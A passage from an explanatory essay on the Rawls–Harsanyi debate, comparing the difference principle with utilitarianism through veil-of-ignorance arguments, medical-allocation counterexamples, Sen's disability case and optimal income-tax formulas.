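The chooser with the threshold rejects R despite its enormous average. But P and Q are equally safe for her, so she has no reason to give up the better prospects in Q. She wants everybody to have enough, whereas the difference principle continues to favour the worst-off after they have enough. Daskal allows that a barrier of this kind might support part of Rawls's first principle, which protects the basic liberties. Refusing any trade between money and freedom of conscience would at least be less strange than refusing one between 12 units of income and 11.

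Kurtulmus argues that the choosers face uncertainty even if they know they have an equal chance of being anyone. Words such as "decent" and "worthwhile" are vague, and philosophical analysis won't give them exact boundaries. The choosers therefore know the odds of getting each share of goods, but not which shares are enough. Kurtulmus doesn't claim that they would adopt the difference principle.

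He compares them to a patient who will die without a drug and has to win the money for it in a lottery. She doesn't know how much of the drug she needs, so she doesn't know what it will cost. Each of three lotteries has three equally likely prizes. Her chances of survival depend on the cost:

| Cost of the dose | First lottery (£60, £50, £40) | Second lottery (£80, £80, £10) | Third lottery (£110, £30, £10) |
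|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | Certain | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| £45 | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| £70 | None | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| £100 | None | None | 1 in 3 |

The second lottery has the highest average prize, about £57 against £50 for the others, but she can't tell from the averages which lottery is most likely to save her. The example partly answers Parfit, because telling people they have equal chances no longer removes the uncertainty. But it doesn't vindicate the maximin rule, under which she would choose the first lottery because its lowest prize, £40, is higher than the others', and would die if the dose cost £70.

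### Could people reject the difference principle without using probabilities?

Rawls's exclusion of probabilities would not help him if people could see that the difference principle was bad for them whoever they were. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) grants that the choosers have no idea how likely they are to be any particular person, but argues that in some cases they can still see that adopting the principle is in nobody's interest.

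Suppose one policy gives two people a utility of 2 each, and another uses a fair coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 1. Applied to final results, the difference principle selects the first policy, because its worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1. But under the second policy, each person has an expected utility of 5.5. A chooser prefers those prospects to a certain 2, and she doesn't need to know her chance of being either person, because the coin gives both the same prospects. She also can't appeal to Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule, because she knows the coin's odds.

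The difference principle avoids this case if we apply it to people's prospects (*ex ante*) rather than to final results (*ex post*). This is closer to what Rawls meant, since he measures what members of a social class can expect over their lives. In *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Chung (2021) says that Gustafsson attacks both versions with a few contrived examples. Chung argues that none of them shows that people in the original position would reject the principle.

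Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) offer two other replies in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*. They say that Gustafsson's models treat a choice for a group as if it were a choice for one person, which assumes what utilitarians need to prove. They also say that the models ignore the fairness built into the original position, where impartiality comes before rational self-interest.

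Both replies have some force in the coin example. After the toss, the loser has 1 when she could have had 2, and it doesn't comfort her that the gamble was good for both people beforehand. But the second reply creates a problem for Rawls, because the original position was meant to show that self-interested people would choose his principles if they didn't know who they were. If fairness overrides their self-interest whenever the two conflict, what they would choose out of self-interest matters less, and the account of fairness has to justify the difference principle more directly.

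In later work that favours utilitarianism, Chung (2023) models an economy in which people differ in productive ability, and finds that if the differences are large enough, utilitarianism makes every member of society better off than Rawls's two principles do. People in the original position could then choose utilitarianism without relying on probabilities or any particular attitude to risk. The result is possible because Rawls measures primary goods instead of well-being and puts the basic liberties first. It cannot apply to a difference principle that maximises the lowest level of well-being, because no feasible alternative could give the worst-off person more. Rawls's defenders could answer that justice should have both features, but they would be defending an arrangement that leaves everyone worse off than utilitarianism would.

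Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) reach another utilitarian conclusion about how much each generation should save for the next. They argue that people who always choose what gives everyone better prospects at each stage of a decision will follow average utilitarianism about final outcomes.

### A disagreement about moral ideals

Rawls had encouraged readers to judge his theory by the standards of decision theory. In 1971 he claimed that a theory of justice is a part of rational choice theory, "perhaps the most significant part" (quoted in Igersheim 2021, *Rawls and the economists*). In a 1985 article he called this claim an error. By then he wanted to use rational choice only within a framework of fair conditions, which he did not try to derive from rationality.

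Rawls's exchange with Harsanyi lasted much longer than their published papers suggest. Carvajalino and Igersheim (2026), in *Between economics and philosophy*, use newly explored archives to trace it from the two men's first encounter in 1964 to the late 1990s. Historians have usually described it as a brief technical disagreement in the 1970s about the maximin rule and average utility, but Carvajalino and Igersheim identify four stages, over which it became a dispute about the moral foundations of justice. They also describe a "philosophical turn" in Harsanyi's later work, overlooked by other scholars, when he kept trying to defend utilitarianism against Rawls's egalitarianism.

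Michael Moehler reaches a similar view by philosophical argument. In an abstract reprinted in the Virginia Tech PPE Program's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Rawls-Harsanyi Dispute* (2018), he argues that Rawls and Harsanyi "aim to model different moral ideals", so they design different choice situations and get different principles. He denies that the dispute is mainly about how to apply decision theory to the original position, and on his account neither man won it.

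The disagreement over equal probabilities fits this interpretation well. Harsanyi's observer assumes she has an equal chance of being each person, which gives everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls wants principles that each person, including the worst off, could accept from their own position. We can't use a theorem about gambles to decide which is the better idea of treating people as equals.

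Moehler's verdict is too even-handed about the maximin rule itself, because Harsanyi's objection to the rule succeeds and Rawls had already conceded most of it. The verdict is more convincing about the difference principle. If people support that principle because of a moral ideal, Harsanyi can't refute it by pointing out that they take everyday risks like crossing streets and flying. He needs cases in which the ideal leads to conclusions that its supporters would find hard to accept.

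## Who should get the scarce medicine?

In one example from Harsanyi's 1975 paper, a doctor has two patients critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover completely. Patient B is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him only a few more months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle B should get the antibiotic, because he is less fortunate. Under utilitarianism A should get it, because he would benefit far more, and Harsanyi thinks this is also the common-sense answer.

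In Harsanyi's other case, a society has met everybody's material needs and has some resources left over. It can spend them on lessons in higher mathematics for someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training that would slightly help someone with a severe intellectual disability. He says the difference principle would require society to fund the training, while utilitarianism would require it to fund the lessons. Again he expects us to side with utilitarianism.

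Arrow had described a third case two years earlier. He wrote that there could easily be medical procedures that keep people "barely alive but with little satisfaction" and are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty. The difference principle would apparently require a society to adopt them.

All three cases resemble the choice between societies X and Y, where the worse-off person gains 1 and the better-off person loses 94. They are more persuasive than that choice because we can picture the people involved. But whether the difference principle gives these verdicts is less clear than Harsanyi and Arrow suggest.

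### Who is worse off without the antibiotic?

Harsanyi calls B the less fortunate patient because of B's condition before anyone gets the drug. The difference principle instead compares the lowest positions that would result from each option, and these may belong to different people.

Rawls stresses this in the *Restatement*, in reply to an example of Parfit's. Suppose India in 1800 could have one of three constitutions. The first would give Indians and British 100 units of primary goods each, the second would give the Indians 120 and the British 110, and the third would give the Indians 115 and the British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its lower figure, 115, is higher than the 100 and 110 under the other two. The Indians are then the worst-off group, and they can complain that they would have had 120 under the second constitution. Rawls answers that "the least advantaged"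 refers to whoever has least under the arrangement we are considering, not to the Indians as such.

We can apply the same method to the two patients. Suppose we measure how well off they are by how long they live. A will reach 80 if he gets the drug, B will live another six months if he gets it, and whoever goes without dies now. The verdict depends on their ages:

| Ages now | Who gets the drug | A lives to | B lives to | Shorter life | Choice under the difference principle |
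|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 30, B is 65 | A | 80 | 65 | 65 | Treat A |
| | B | 30 | 65.5 | 30 | |
| Both are 50 | A | 80 | 50 | 50 | Tie, which leximin breaks for A |
| | B | 50 | 50.5 | 50 | |
| A is 60, B is 40 | A | 80 | 40 | 40 | |
| | B | 60 | 40.5 | 40.5 | Treat B |

If A is 30 and B is 65, the difference principle agrees with Harsanyi's common-sense view that A should get the drug. A would have the shorter life if he died now, so he has the stronger claim. If both patients are 50, one of them will die at 50 whatever the doctor does, so the choice under leximin depends on how long the other will live. A would live to 80 with the drug and B only to 50.5, so A should get it. The difference principle gives B the drug only when B is younger than A.

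The ages illustrate a general rule. Under the difference principle, B gets the drug only if he would be worse off without it than A would be. In that case, withholding the drug from B makes his untreated position the minimum, however well A does. Giving it to B lifts him above that level, and A stays above it even without the drug. The same reasoning favours A if A's untreated position is lower.

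Harsanyi could therefore repair his example by making the cancer patient younger. If he is 40 and the other patient is 60, the difference principle requires giving up twenty years of the older patient's life to give the younger one six months. Harsanyi could also measure how good the patients' lives have been instead of how long. If both are 50 but B has spent the last ten years in pain, B's life has been worse than A's, so B gets the drug. But if we count only the life still to come, both have nothing without the drug, and leximin gives it to A because he would have the better future with it.

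None of these calculations makes the difference principle sensitive to how much each patient gains. In the case of the two 50-year-olds, leximin reaches the popular verdict because 80 is more than 50.5, not because A would gain thirty years and B only six months. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* discusses a comparison that shows this. Leximin ranks a distribution of (6, 6, 2) above one of (55, 5, 2) because one person gets an extra unit, even though another loses 49.

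### The gifted mathematician

The difference principle is harder to defend in the education case. Suppose the disabled person has a utility of 10 without the training and 11 with it, while the mathematician has 50 without the lessons and 80 with them.

| | Mathematician | Disabled person | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the lessons | 80 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Pay for the training | 50 | 11 | 61 | 11 |

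A could turn out to be the worse-off patient because whoever misses the antibiotic dies. A mathematician who misses her lessons, by contrast, is disappointed but still far better off than the disabled person. Because he is worse off whatever the society does, changing their ages makes no difference and leximin has no tie to break. Maximin therefore favors his training as long as it helps him at all.

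A defender of Rawls might answer that the mathematician's work will benefit other people, perhaps including disabled people, since medical imaging depends on mathematics. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls allows schools to give more attention to gifted pupils if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured. But Harsanyi could change the example so that she studies pure mathematics and the only benefit of her work is her own lifelong satisfaction.

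Another possible answer is that the training isn't trivial. Rawls writes that education should not be valued only for its economic returns, and that it is at least as important for enabling a person to enjoy the culture of his society, take part in its affairs and have a secure sense of his own worth. Someone who learns to dress himself or to use a bus may gain all of these to some degree, which is a good reason to doubt outsiders who call such gains slight. But a utilitarian can accept this answer and raise the disabled person's 11 to 45. The two rules then agree in this case, though they still disagree whenever the gain really is slight.

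Rawls could also point out that his principle concerns primary goods. If both people have the same income, rights and opportunities, the disabled person doesn't count as worse off on the index of primary goods, and the difference principle gives him no priority. Rawls also put the most severe disabilities outside his theory. This answers Harsanyi's objection that Rawls does too much for the disabled person, but it confirms Sen's objection that he does too little.

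The principle of fair opportunity, which ranks above the difference principle, might give the mathematician a claim of her own. If rich children with her talent can study higher mathematics, she should be able to do so even if her parents are poor. But it doesn't follow that a society has to offer the subject to anyone.

### A doctor's choice and a society's choice

Rawls replied to the medical example in his May 1974 paper. He wrote that the difference principle is "a macro not a micro principle" and is not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. He added that these situations presumably need other principles.

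Rawls meant his principles for choosing institutions, not for separately making each decision about who gets what. This limit was already in his 1971 book, and Arrow mentions it in his review, so Rawls didn't invent it to escape Harsanyi's objection.

In his postscript, Harsanyi finds it strange that a basic moral principle should hold for large numbers of people but not for small ones. He adds that the number of people in his examples was never important, and restates them for hundreds of thousands. For example, a whole society may have too little of a life-saving drug and have to decide whether to give it to the patients who would benefit most or to those in the worst condition.

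If the doctor and the government differed only in the number of patients, Harsanyi would be right that someone has to say how many patients it takes before the right answer changes from A to B. But "macro" was an unfortunate word for what Rawls had in mind. A large university is bigger than a small country, yet it isn't part of the basic structure. The basic structure is different because we are born into it, can't easily leave it and have our prospects shaped by it throughout our lives. In the *Restatement*, Rawls similarly says it would hardly be sensible to require parents to treat their children according to political principles, although the law has to protect the children from abuse and neglect. It isn't odd for a theory to have one principle for designing a tax system and another for dividing a cake among children.

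This defence works for the doctor with two patients but not for the restated version, because a government that decides which patients its hospitals will treat is designing an institution, one that affects people's lives at least as much as taxation does. So Rawls needs another answer, and his theory contains one that he didn't give in 1974.

In Rawls's theory, the least advantaged are a social class. He suggests defining it, for example, as everyone with no more than the average income and wealth of unskilled workers, or everyone with less than half the median. He judges institutions by what an average member of this class can expect over a whole life. Cancer patients aren't a class in this sense, since some are rich and some poor, and most were healthy for most of their lives.

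Suppose 200,000 people in the lowest income class catch pneumonia, and the health service has 100,000 doses of the drug that treats it. With the drug, the half who are otherwise healthy would live another 40 years, and the half who have terminal cancer would live another six months. Treating the otherwise healthy patients would give members of the class a total of 4 million more years of life, compared with 50,000 for treating the cancer patients. People who live longer also have more years of income, so the average member of the class has much better prospects if the otherwise healthy patients get the drug. The difference principle, applied to a class, therefore favors treating them, as utilitarianism does.

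Rawls can therefore reject Harsanyi's description of what his principle requires, even for a whole country. But he does so by adding up gains and losses within the lowest class and favoring the larger total, which is what Harsanyi recommends for everybody. Rawls called his principle a "limited aggregative principle" and admitted that the boundary of the class would be somewhat arbitrary. The cancer patients in the example are among the poorest people in society as well as the sickest, but the difference principle does not protect them from the larger interests of others in their class.

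Maximin's absolute priority for the worst-off returns when the patients belong to different classes. Suppose that the 100,000 cancer patients are retired labourers who became ill from working with asbestos, and that the otherwise healthy patients are well-paid office workers. Giving the drug to the office workers still saves 4 million years of life, but none of those years go to the lowest class. If this decision is considered by itself, maximin requires giving the drug to the labourers.

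Rawls would object to considering this case by itself. A society could treat the office workers and use the taxes they pay over the next 40 years to improve the lives of the lowest class, for instance through better pensions and safer workplaces. The difference principle prefers this if it does more for the class than giving some of its members six extra months of life. This reply is sensible and probably covers most real cases, but it depends on the transfer actually taking place. If the transfer can't be arranged, the principle requires the health service to save 50,000 years of life rather than 4 million, and Harsanyi's objection is as strong as it was for two patients.

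The restriction to institutions is an even weaker reply to the education case, because governments set education budgets and Rawls himself applied the difference principle to schools in 1971. Averaging over a class is also harder here. Pneumonia strikes people in the middle of their lives, so members of the same class can share the risk beforehand, but a severe intellectual disability is usually there from birth. To share that risk, we would have to imagine people who don't yet know what abilities they'll be born with and ask what they can expect on average, which is close to Harsanyi's own method.

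The difference principle may not be the part of Rawls's theory that should govern medicine. Daniels connects health care with fair opportunity. *The liberty principle and universal health care* (2008) instead connects it with the basic liberties, on the ground that illness threatens them, as Rawls himself recognised. But the paper also identifies a circularity in this approach: we can't decide how to spend the health budget until we know which liberties it has to protect, and we can't decide which liberties to protect until we know how the money will be spent. It proposes designing the list of liberties and the health system together. On either approach, the difference principle no longer governs who gets the antibiotic, but protecting everybody's liberty or opportunity still leaves open who should get the last dose. Similarly, Gibson calls the application of leximin to medicine "loosely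 Rawlsian in inspiration" and finds its exact relation to Rawls's considered view unclear.

### Arrow's costly procedures

Arrow's example already involved a whole society, so Rawls can't dismiss it as a micro problem. Suppose one person in a thousand needs the procedure. Let death have a utility of 0, being barely alive 1, poverty 2 and an ordinary comfortable life 10.

| | Patient | Each of the other 999 | Sum | Minimum |
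|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the procedure | 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |
| With the procedure | 1 | 2 | 1,999 | 1 |

If we compare individuals' final positions, the difference principle requires the procedure, and everybody becomes poor. It would stop requiring this only if poverty were worse than being barely alive. If poverty were rated 0.5, for example, the minimum with the procedure would still be higher than 0, but society would then have to look for a cheaper level of treatment that left the poor and the patients equally badly off.

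The result depends on treating death as the worst position. If we counted only people who are still alive, the minimum without the procedure would be 10, because the patient would no longer be included. Nobody should want that version of the principle, since a society could raise its minimum by letting its most miserable members die. If we compare complete lives instead, as Rawls does, a patient who has had 70 good years may not be the worst-off person, in which case the principle gives no reason to impoverish everyone to prolong his life. It would still give a reason to do so for a patient who has been ill since childhood.

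Rawls has a better answer if he compares people's prospects before anyone falls ill. Each person then has one chance in a thousand of needing the procedure, and their expected utility is 9.99 if the health system doesn't offer it and 2.00 if it does. A poor worker choosing between the two health systems in advance would refuse to become destitute for a small chance of being kept barely alive. The procedure makes the lowest class's prospects worse, so it fails the difference principle. Rawls's later instructions to legislators about how far to extend health care lead to the same conclusion.

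Arrow doesn't consider this reply but reports a different one, that Rawls thinks such extreme conflicts won't occur in practice because the fortunes of different classes rise and fall together. The reply from prospects is better because it doesn't assume that those fortunes are linked, though it does need estimates of how likely people are to fall ill. Rawls can use such estimates, since legislators know how common different illnesses are even if the people behind the veil don't.

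### Does either rule use people as means?

Rawls's acceptance of large losses for the better-off is based on an idea he takes from Immanuel Kant, that we should treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. He interprets it as a rule for designing institutions. In his view, we treat people as ends if we give up any gains that don't improve their prospects too, and as means if we are willing to lower their prospects so that others can expect more.

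Rawls says utilitarianism treats people as both ends and means. It treats them as ends by giving everyone's welfare the same weight, and he quotes Bentham's formula that everybody is to count for one and nobody for more than one. But it also uses them as means, because it allows higher prospects for some people to make up for lower prospects for others who already have less. He thinks his own principles exclude even the tendency to use people as means.

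Arrow replies that he doesn't follow the argument at all. The difference principle requires the better-off to make sacrifices for the worse-off whenever this helps. In Rawls's system, and in Arrow's own values, people with more ability are supposed to use it on behalf of people with less, and Arrow asks, "is this not using some people as means?" He approves of this sacrifice but denies that it distinguishes Rawls from the utilitarians.

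If Harsanyi's patient A is 60 and patient B is 40, a doctor who follows the difference principle takes twenty years of life from A to give B six months. Anyone who says that treating A would use B as a means has to explain why treating B doesn't use A as a means. For Harsanyi, treating people as equals means giving the same weight to equally important interests, whoever has them. A loses because his interests count for nothing against B's, and it isn't clear why he should see this as respectful.

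Rawls has two answers, though he didn't address them to these patients. One is that a talented person who earns less because of the difference principle still has more than the people who benefit from it, and usually more than she would have under strict equality. The unskilled worker whose prospects a utilitarian lowers already had less and now has even less. In the medical example, A dies at 60, having lived twenty years longer than B would have without the drug. Asking A to accept this is really different from asking B to die at 40.

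Rawls's other answer is that taxing natural ability would restrict people's liberty. Arrow had pointed out that a government could remove the conflict between equality and incentives by taxing people according to their ability instead of their earnings, since nobody could then reduce the tax by working less. The tax would rely on people telling the truth about how much they could earn, and Arrow asks whether justice would oblige them to do so. In the *Restatement*, Rawls rejects such a tax because ability is hard to measure and because gifted people would be forced into highly paid occupations to pay it. For example, a woman who could be a surgeon but wanted to be a nun would owe a surgeon's taxes. Rawls says our natural endowments belong to us and not to society. The difference principle leaves us free not to use them, and only sets the terms on which we can profit from them.

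This second answer is a good reply to the charge that Rawls treats talented people as public property. But it depends on the priority of the basic liberties, which a utilitarian could also accept, as in the mixed view that Rawls discusses. The remaining argument for the difference principle itself is that it is worse to impose a loss on someone who already has less. Many people believe this, and they may be right. But Arrow's question shows that talk of means and ends doesn't independently support it. Both rules require some people to give something up for others, and we have to decide whose sacrifice is acceptable before we can say who is being used.

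### How much can examples prove?

Rawls was wary of counterexamples in general. In 1971 he wrote that they may only show us what we already know, that our theory is wrong somewhere. He thought all moral theories are probably mistaken in places, so the important thing is to find out how often and how badly each goes wrong, and which comes closest to the truth overall.

Rawls later added in the *Restatement* that a fair counterexample must satisfy all the assumptions on which the difference principle depends. The basic liberties and fair opportunity must already be in place. There must be a fairly continuous range of possible institutions to choose from, not two or three isolated options, and the worst-off must be a group identified by income and wealth. He says "we get nonsense" if we ignore these points and apply the difference principle alone.

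By these standards the two pneumonia patients aren't a counterexample. But the conditions that protect the difference principle also make it somewhat less interesting, because the more of them Rawls adds, the less guidance it gives in situations where people need it, such as a hospital with too little of a drug. Harsanyi also uses his examples to ask whether the size of a gain or loss matters morally, and the conditions don't answer that question. If size matters on a hospital ward, a defender of the difference principle has to explain why it stops mattering when we design a society. Rawls's reasons concerning public agreement and the strains of commitment might explain this, but merely stating that his principle is for institutions does not.

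Harsanyi's appeal to common sense also needs checking. In *Which patients do I treat?*, Ahlert, Felder and Vogt asked future economists and physicians to allocate resources among recipients who differed in the minimum they needed and in how much they benefited. Some participants saw the problem described in medical terms and others in neutral terms. The economists tended to maximise their own payoff. The physicians' choices were closer to treating as many people as possible, and to what Ahlert and colleagues classify as Rawlsian. This is some evidence that people with medical training don't just look for the largest total benefit. It doesn't count for much against Harsanyi's own example, because the participants weren't choosing between a complete recovery and a few months of life, and someone who generally prefers to help needier patients could still give the antibiotic to A.

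### Sen's case against utilitarianism

If examples count against the difference principle, they also count against utilitarianism. Sen's example of a disabled person who gets less utility than others from any given income is as awkward for Harsanyi as the antibiotic is for Rawls. Suppose that A and B have 100 units of income to share. A's utility is the square root of A's income, and B, who is disabled, gets half the square root of B's.

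A utilitarian moves income to whoever would benefit more from the next unit, until both would benefit equally. With these utilities, this happens when A has four times as much income as B. The difference principle, applied to utility, raises the lower utility until the two are equal, which happens when B has four times as much income as A.

| | A's income | B's income | A's utility | B's utility | Sum |
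|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Highest minimum | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

Because of a disability, B is worse off than A even when they have the same income. The utilitarian then takes 30 of B's 50 units and gives them to A, which adds to B's disadvantage. This violates an axiom that Sen proposed in 1973 to exclude such distributions: if one person is worse off than another at every level of income, a just distribution should give that person more income than the other.

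Harsanyi could reply, correctly, that many disabilities make money more useful to a person. Suppose B needs 20 units for a wheelchair and treatment, and after that gets as much from each unit as A does, so that B's utility is the square root of the income left. Giving B 60 and A 40 now produces both the highest sum and the highest minimum, with a utility of 6.32 for each. Utilitarians and followers of Rawls can agree to pay the costs of a disability that money can largely make up for, such as haemophilia in Arrow's example. They disagree when the disability makes all income less useful, as chronic pain or depression might.

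This is the same kind of person as in Harsanyi's education case, someone whose disability makes resources less useful to him. Sen's example is a problem for utilitarians and Harsanyi's is one for Rawlsians, yet the two need differ only in how much less useful the resources are. Suppose B gets only a tenth as much utility as A from any income. Maximizing the sum of utilities now gives A about 99 units of income and B about 1, which seems even harsher than before. But maximizing the minimum utility gives B about 99 and A about 1. Compared with equal incomes, this lowers A's utility from 7.07 to 1.00 in order to raise B's from 0.71 to 1.00.

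Few people would be happy with either of these distributions. Someone might want B to have more than half the income when B gets half as much from it, but not 99 percent when B gets a tenth as much. That person has to consider both how badly off B is and how much the money would help. The difference principle ignores how much the money would help, while utilitarianism ignores how badly off B is.

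## Do the two rules recommend different policies in practice?

In the antibiotic case and Arrow's example of costly medical procedures, a small gain for the worst-off requires a large sacrifice from others. Rawls thought real societies would hardly ever face such choices. Their governments mostly decide about taxes, benefits and investment, and economists can work out what each rule recommends for these decisions.

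### Close-knittedness

Rawls sets extreme sacrifices aside because of how he thinks economies work. If we raise the prospects of the better-off, he writes, "the situation of the worst off is continuously improved", because higher rewards presumably cover the costs of training and encourage people to do their jobs better. For example, high pay may attract able people into surgery, which helps a cleaner who needs an operation. Arrow discusses this assumption under the name "close-knittedness".

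Arrow thinks it looks clearly false. A government can cut welfare payments and the top rates of income tax at the same time, so that the rich gain and the poor lose. Rawls holds that we must consider his principles together, including the demand that every position be open to all. Arrow replies that even perfect equality of opportunity would leave people with different genes and luck, and with different upbringings, since Rawls doesn't propose to abolish the family. Once incomes are unequal for these reasons, the interests of rich and poor can conflict.

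If close-knittedness held, everybody's satisfaction would rise and fall together, so the arrangement that is best for the worst-off would be best for everyone else and have the highest sum. The difference principle and utilitarianism would then recommend the same policies. Rawls can therefore use close-knittedness to avoid recommending the costly procedures, but only by giving up his practical disagreement with the utilitarians.

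Arrow thinks that the two rules differ little in practice, but that the difference principle would have unacceptable results in any world where they recommended different policies. Harsanyi agrees that the results would be unacceptable in such a world, but he thinks the rules do differ in important cases, so he concludes that the difference principle does have unacceptable results.

Arrow's dilemma is weaker than it looks because Rawls doesn't need people's interests to always agree. He wrote that gains for the better-off help the worst-off up to a certain point, but Arrow's quotation leaves out this qualification. In the pay example at the beginning, the worker and the entrepreneur both gained from a moderate pay gap, but widening it further helped only the entrepreneur.

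Rawls draws a curve of this shape in the *Restatement*. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that each point shows the after-tax incomes of a more and a less advantaged group under a given rate of taxation and transfer. The curve starts at equal division, where taxes are so high that talented people have little incentive to develop and use their abilities. As taxes fall, both groups gain until the less advantaged group reaches its highest income. The difference principle selects that point. Rawls marks the utilitarian optimum further along the curve, where the more advantaged group has gained more than the less advantaged group has lost. How much the rules differ in practice depends on the distance between these two points.

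### Taxes and incentives

If the total income of a society were fixed, both rules would make incomes equal. The difference principle would require taking from the rich as long as anyone was poorer. Utilitarianism would require the same, assuming that everyone has the same utility function and that extra money matters less to people who have more. The economist Francis Edgeworth reached this conclusion about utilitarianism in the nineteenth century. Arrow calls Edgeworth "really very conservative" and says Edgeworth was glad to escape the conclusion by pointing to incentives.

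People who keep less of what they earn may work less. Above some tax rate on the more able, a further increase reduces their work so much that the government collects less money for the worst-off. Arrow says that the economy becomes close-knit at that rate. Below it, a tax increase helps the poor at the expense of the rich, and above it, a tax cut would help both.

Arrow complains that Rawls supports progressive taxes on income and inheritance without explaining how to set the rates. He says a philosopher needn't supply numbers, but a theory of justice should include a rule for deriving a tax schedule from the facts.

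*Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (Piketty and Saez 2012) derives such rules for a simple tax system. Each person pays the same percentage *t* of their earnings, and the government returns the revenue as an equal cash grant to everyone. Average earnings, *Z*, depend on the share of their pay that people keep, 1 − *t*. The *elasticity* of earnings, *e*, is the percentage by which earnings rise when that share rises by 1 percent.

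Suppose that the worst-off people earn nothing and live on the grant. The difference principle then requires the tax rate that raises the most revenue. If the government increases the rate by a small amount *d*, it collects an extra *dZ* per person as long as nobody works less. But the share people keep has fallen by a proportion *d*/(1 − *t*), so earnings fall by *e* times that proportion, and the government loses *t* on each pound that people no longer earn. The loss is *dZ* × *te*/(1 − *t*). Revenue is highest when the gain equals the loss, which means that *te*/(1 − *t*) = 1, or

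*t* = 1/(1 + *e*)

A utilitarian must also count what the tax costs the people who pay it. Let an extra pound have a value of 1 to the average person, and let *g* be its average value when we weight people by their earnings. *g* is less than 1 because high earners need an extra pound least. The tax increase now costs earners *g* × *dZ* in value, and it is worth making as long as the addition to the grant is worth more than that. At the best rate the two are equal, so 1 − *te*/(1 − *t*) = *g*, which gives

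*t* = (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*)

The formula includes no separate cost for people who decide to work less. They were already working the hours that suited them best, so a small change in their hours hardly affects their well-being. If *g* is 0, the utilitarian formula turns into the difference principle's. If *g* is 0.5, meaning that a pound is worth half as much to earners as to the average person, the results are:

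| Elasticity of earnings | Best tax rate under the difference principle | Best tax rate under utilitarianism (*g* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |

Piketty and Saez report that most estimates of the elasticity lie between 0.1 and 0.4. They consider 0.25 reasonable but stress that economists remain quite uncertain. They calculate *g* from the US earnings distribution instead of assuming it. If a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the utilitarian rate at an elasticity of 0.25 is 61 percent.

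These figures support Arrow's view that the practical differences are small, at least by the standards of ordinary politics. When Piketty and Saez wrote, even the countries with the highest taxes collected only about half of their national income, and the United States collected about 35 percent. At an elasticity of 0.25, a rate of 35 percent would be right only if *g* were about 0.87, meaning that a pound mattered almost as much to high earners as to anyone else. A government following either Rawls or Harsanyi would therefore start by raising taxes, and could raise them a long way before the two disagreed.

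Harsanyi's side can point to what happens after that. Suppose that people would earn £40,000 on average without any tax, and that the elasticity is always 0.25:

| Tax rate | Average earnings | Grant (the whole income of someone who earns nothing) | Final income of someone who earns twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £33,600 | £16,800 | £50,500 |
| 67% | £30,400 | £20,300 | £40,500 |
| 80% | £26,700 | £21,400 | £32,100 |
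| 90% | £22,500 | £20,200 | £24,700 |

Raising the rate from 67 to 80 percent gives the poorest people another £1,100 a year and costs the high earner £8,400, although she also gets more free time. This is a milder version of the choice between societies X and Y. Raising the rate from 80 to 90 percent lowers everybody's income, so neither rule would recommend it.

The gap also depends on who the worst-off are. Rawls often describes them as unskilled workers, who both pay the tax and receive the grant. Suppose that the lowest group earns half the average wage and that we judge its position by well-being. If we give all the weight to this group, *g* becomes 0.5, and the difference principle recommends 67 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, the same rate as the utilitarian in the table. The two rules recommend different rates again if we count people who can't work at all among the worst-off.

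### What the economists of the 1970s found

The tax systems in these calculations have a single rate. In 1971 the British economist James Mirrlees studied the harder problem of rates that vary with income. He had expected utilitarian reasoning to justify high taxes, but in most of his examples the rates were well under 50%, and the schedule was close to a flat tax combined with a payment to the poorest. His examples assumed that people respond quite strongly to taxes, which is one reason later economists have often arrived at higher rates.

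Two years later Anthony Atkinson made similar calculations for the difference principle and found tax rates considerably higher than the utilitarian ones, though still far below 100 percent. Edmund Phelps, who also studied the difference principle, found that the tax on an extra pound should fall to zero for the person with the highest income. If nobody earns more than £10 million, a government gives up no revenue by exempting income above that amount, and the top earner may decide to work more. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism. Phelps's result is of very little help in deciding how to tax everybody else who is rich.

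Mirrlees assumed that people rationally calculate how much to work, though he thought this might be "seriously unrealistic" at high incomes, where some people seem to work for reasons that have little to do with money. If they do, the elasticity at the top is lower, and taxes there should be higher under both rules. He also assumed that nobody could emigrate to escape a tax, which makes high rates look more attractive than they are. People also respond to taxes by moving income into forms that are taxed less, and governments can limit this by closing loopholes.

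G. A. Cohen, a Marxist critic of Rawls, argued that talented people who really accepted the difference principle would not demand extra pay for doing work that helps the poor. If everyone thought this way, taxes would not discourage work, the elasticity would be zero, and both formulas would give a rate of 100 percent. Incomes would again be equal, and Rawls and the utilitarians would have nothing to disagree about.

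Harsanyi granted that the maximin approach can be a useful approximation in the theory of taxation. It is convenient because the formula for the difference principle requires only the elasticity when the worst-off earn nothing, whereas the utilitarian formula also requires an estimate of how much an extra pound is worth to people with different incomes. But Harsanyi took the utilitarian answer to be the right one, so the approximation is useful only as long as it stays close to that answer.

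### Could utilitarian taxes be better for everyone?

In Chung's 2023 model of taxation, utilitarianism leaves everybody better off than Rawls's principles do. The model has a more productive group, which earns *b* pounds an hour, and a less productive group, which earns 1. Everyone's well-being is the square root of their income plus their hours of leisure. The government taxes only the more productive group and gives the money to the other. Utilitarianism selects the tax rate with the highest total well-being, while the difference principle selects the rate that gives the poorer group the highest income.

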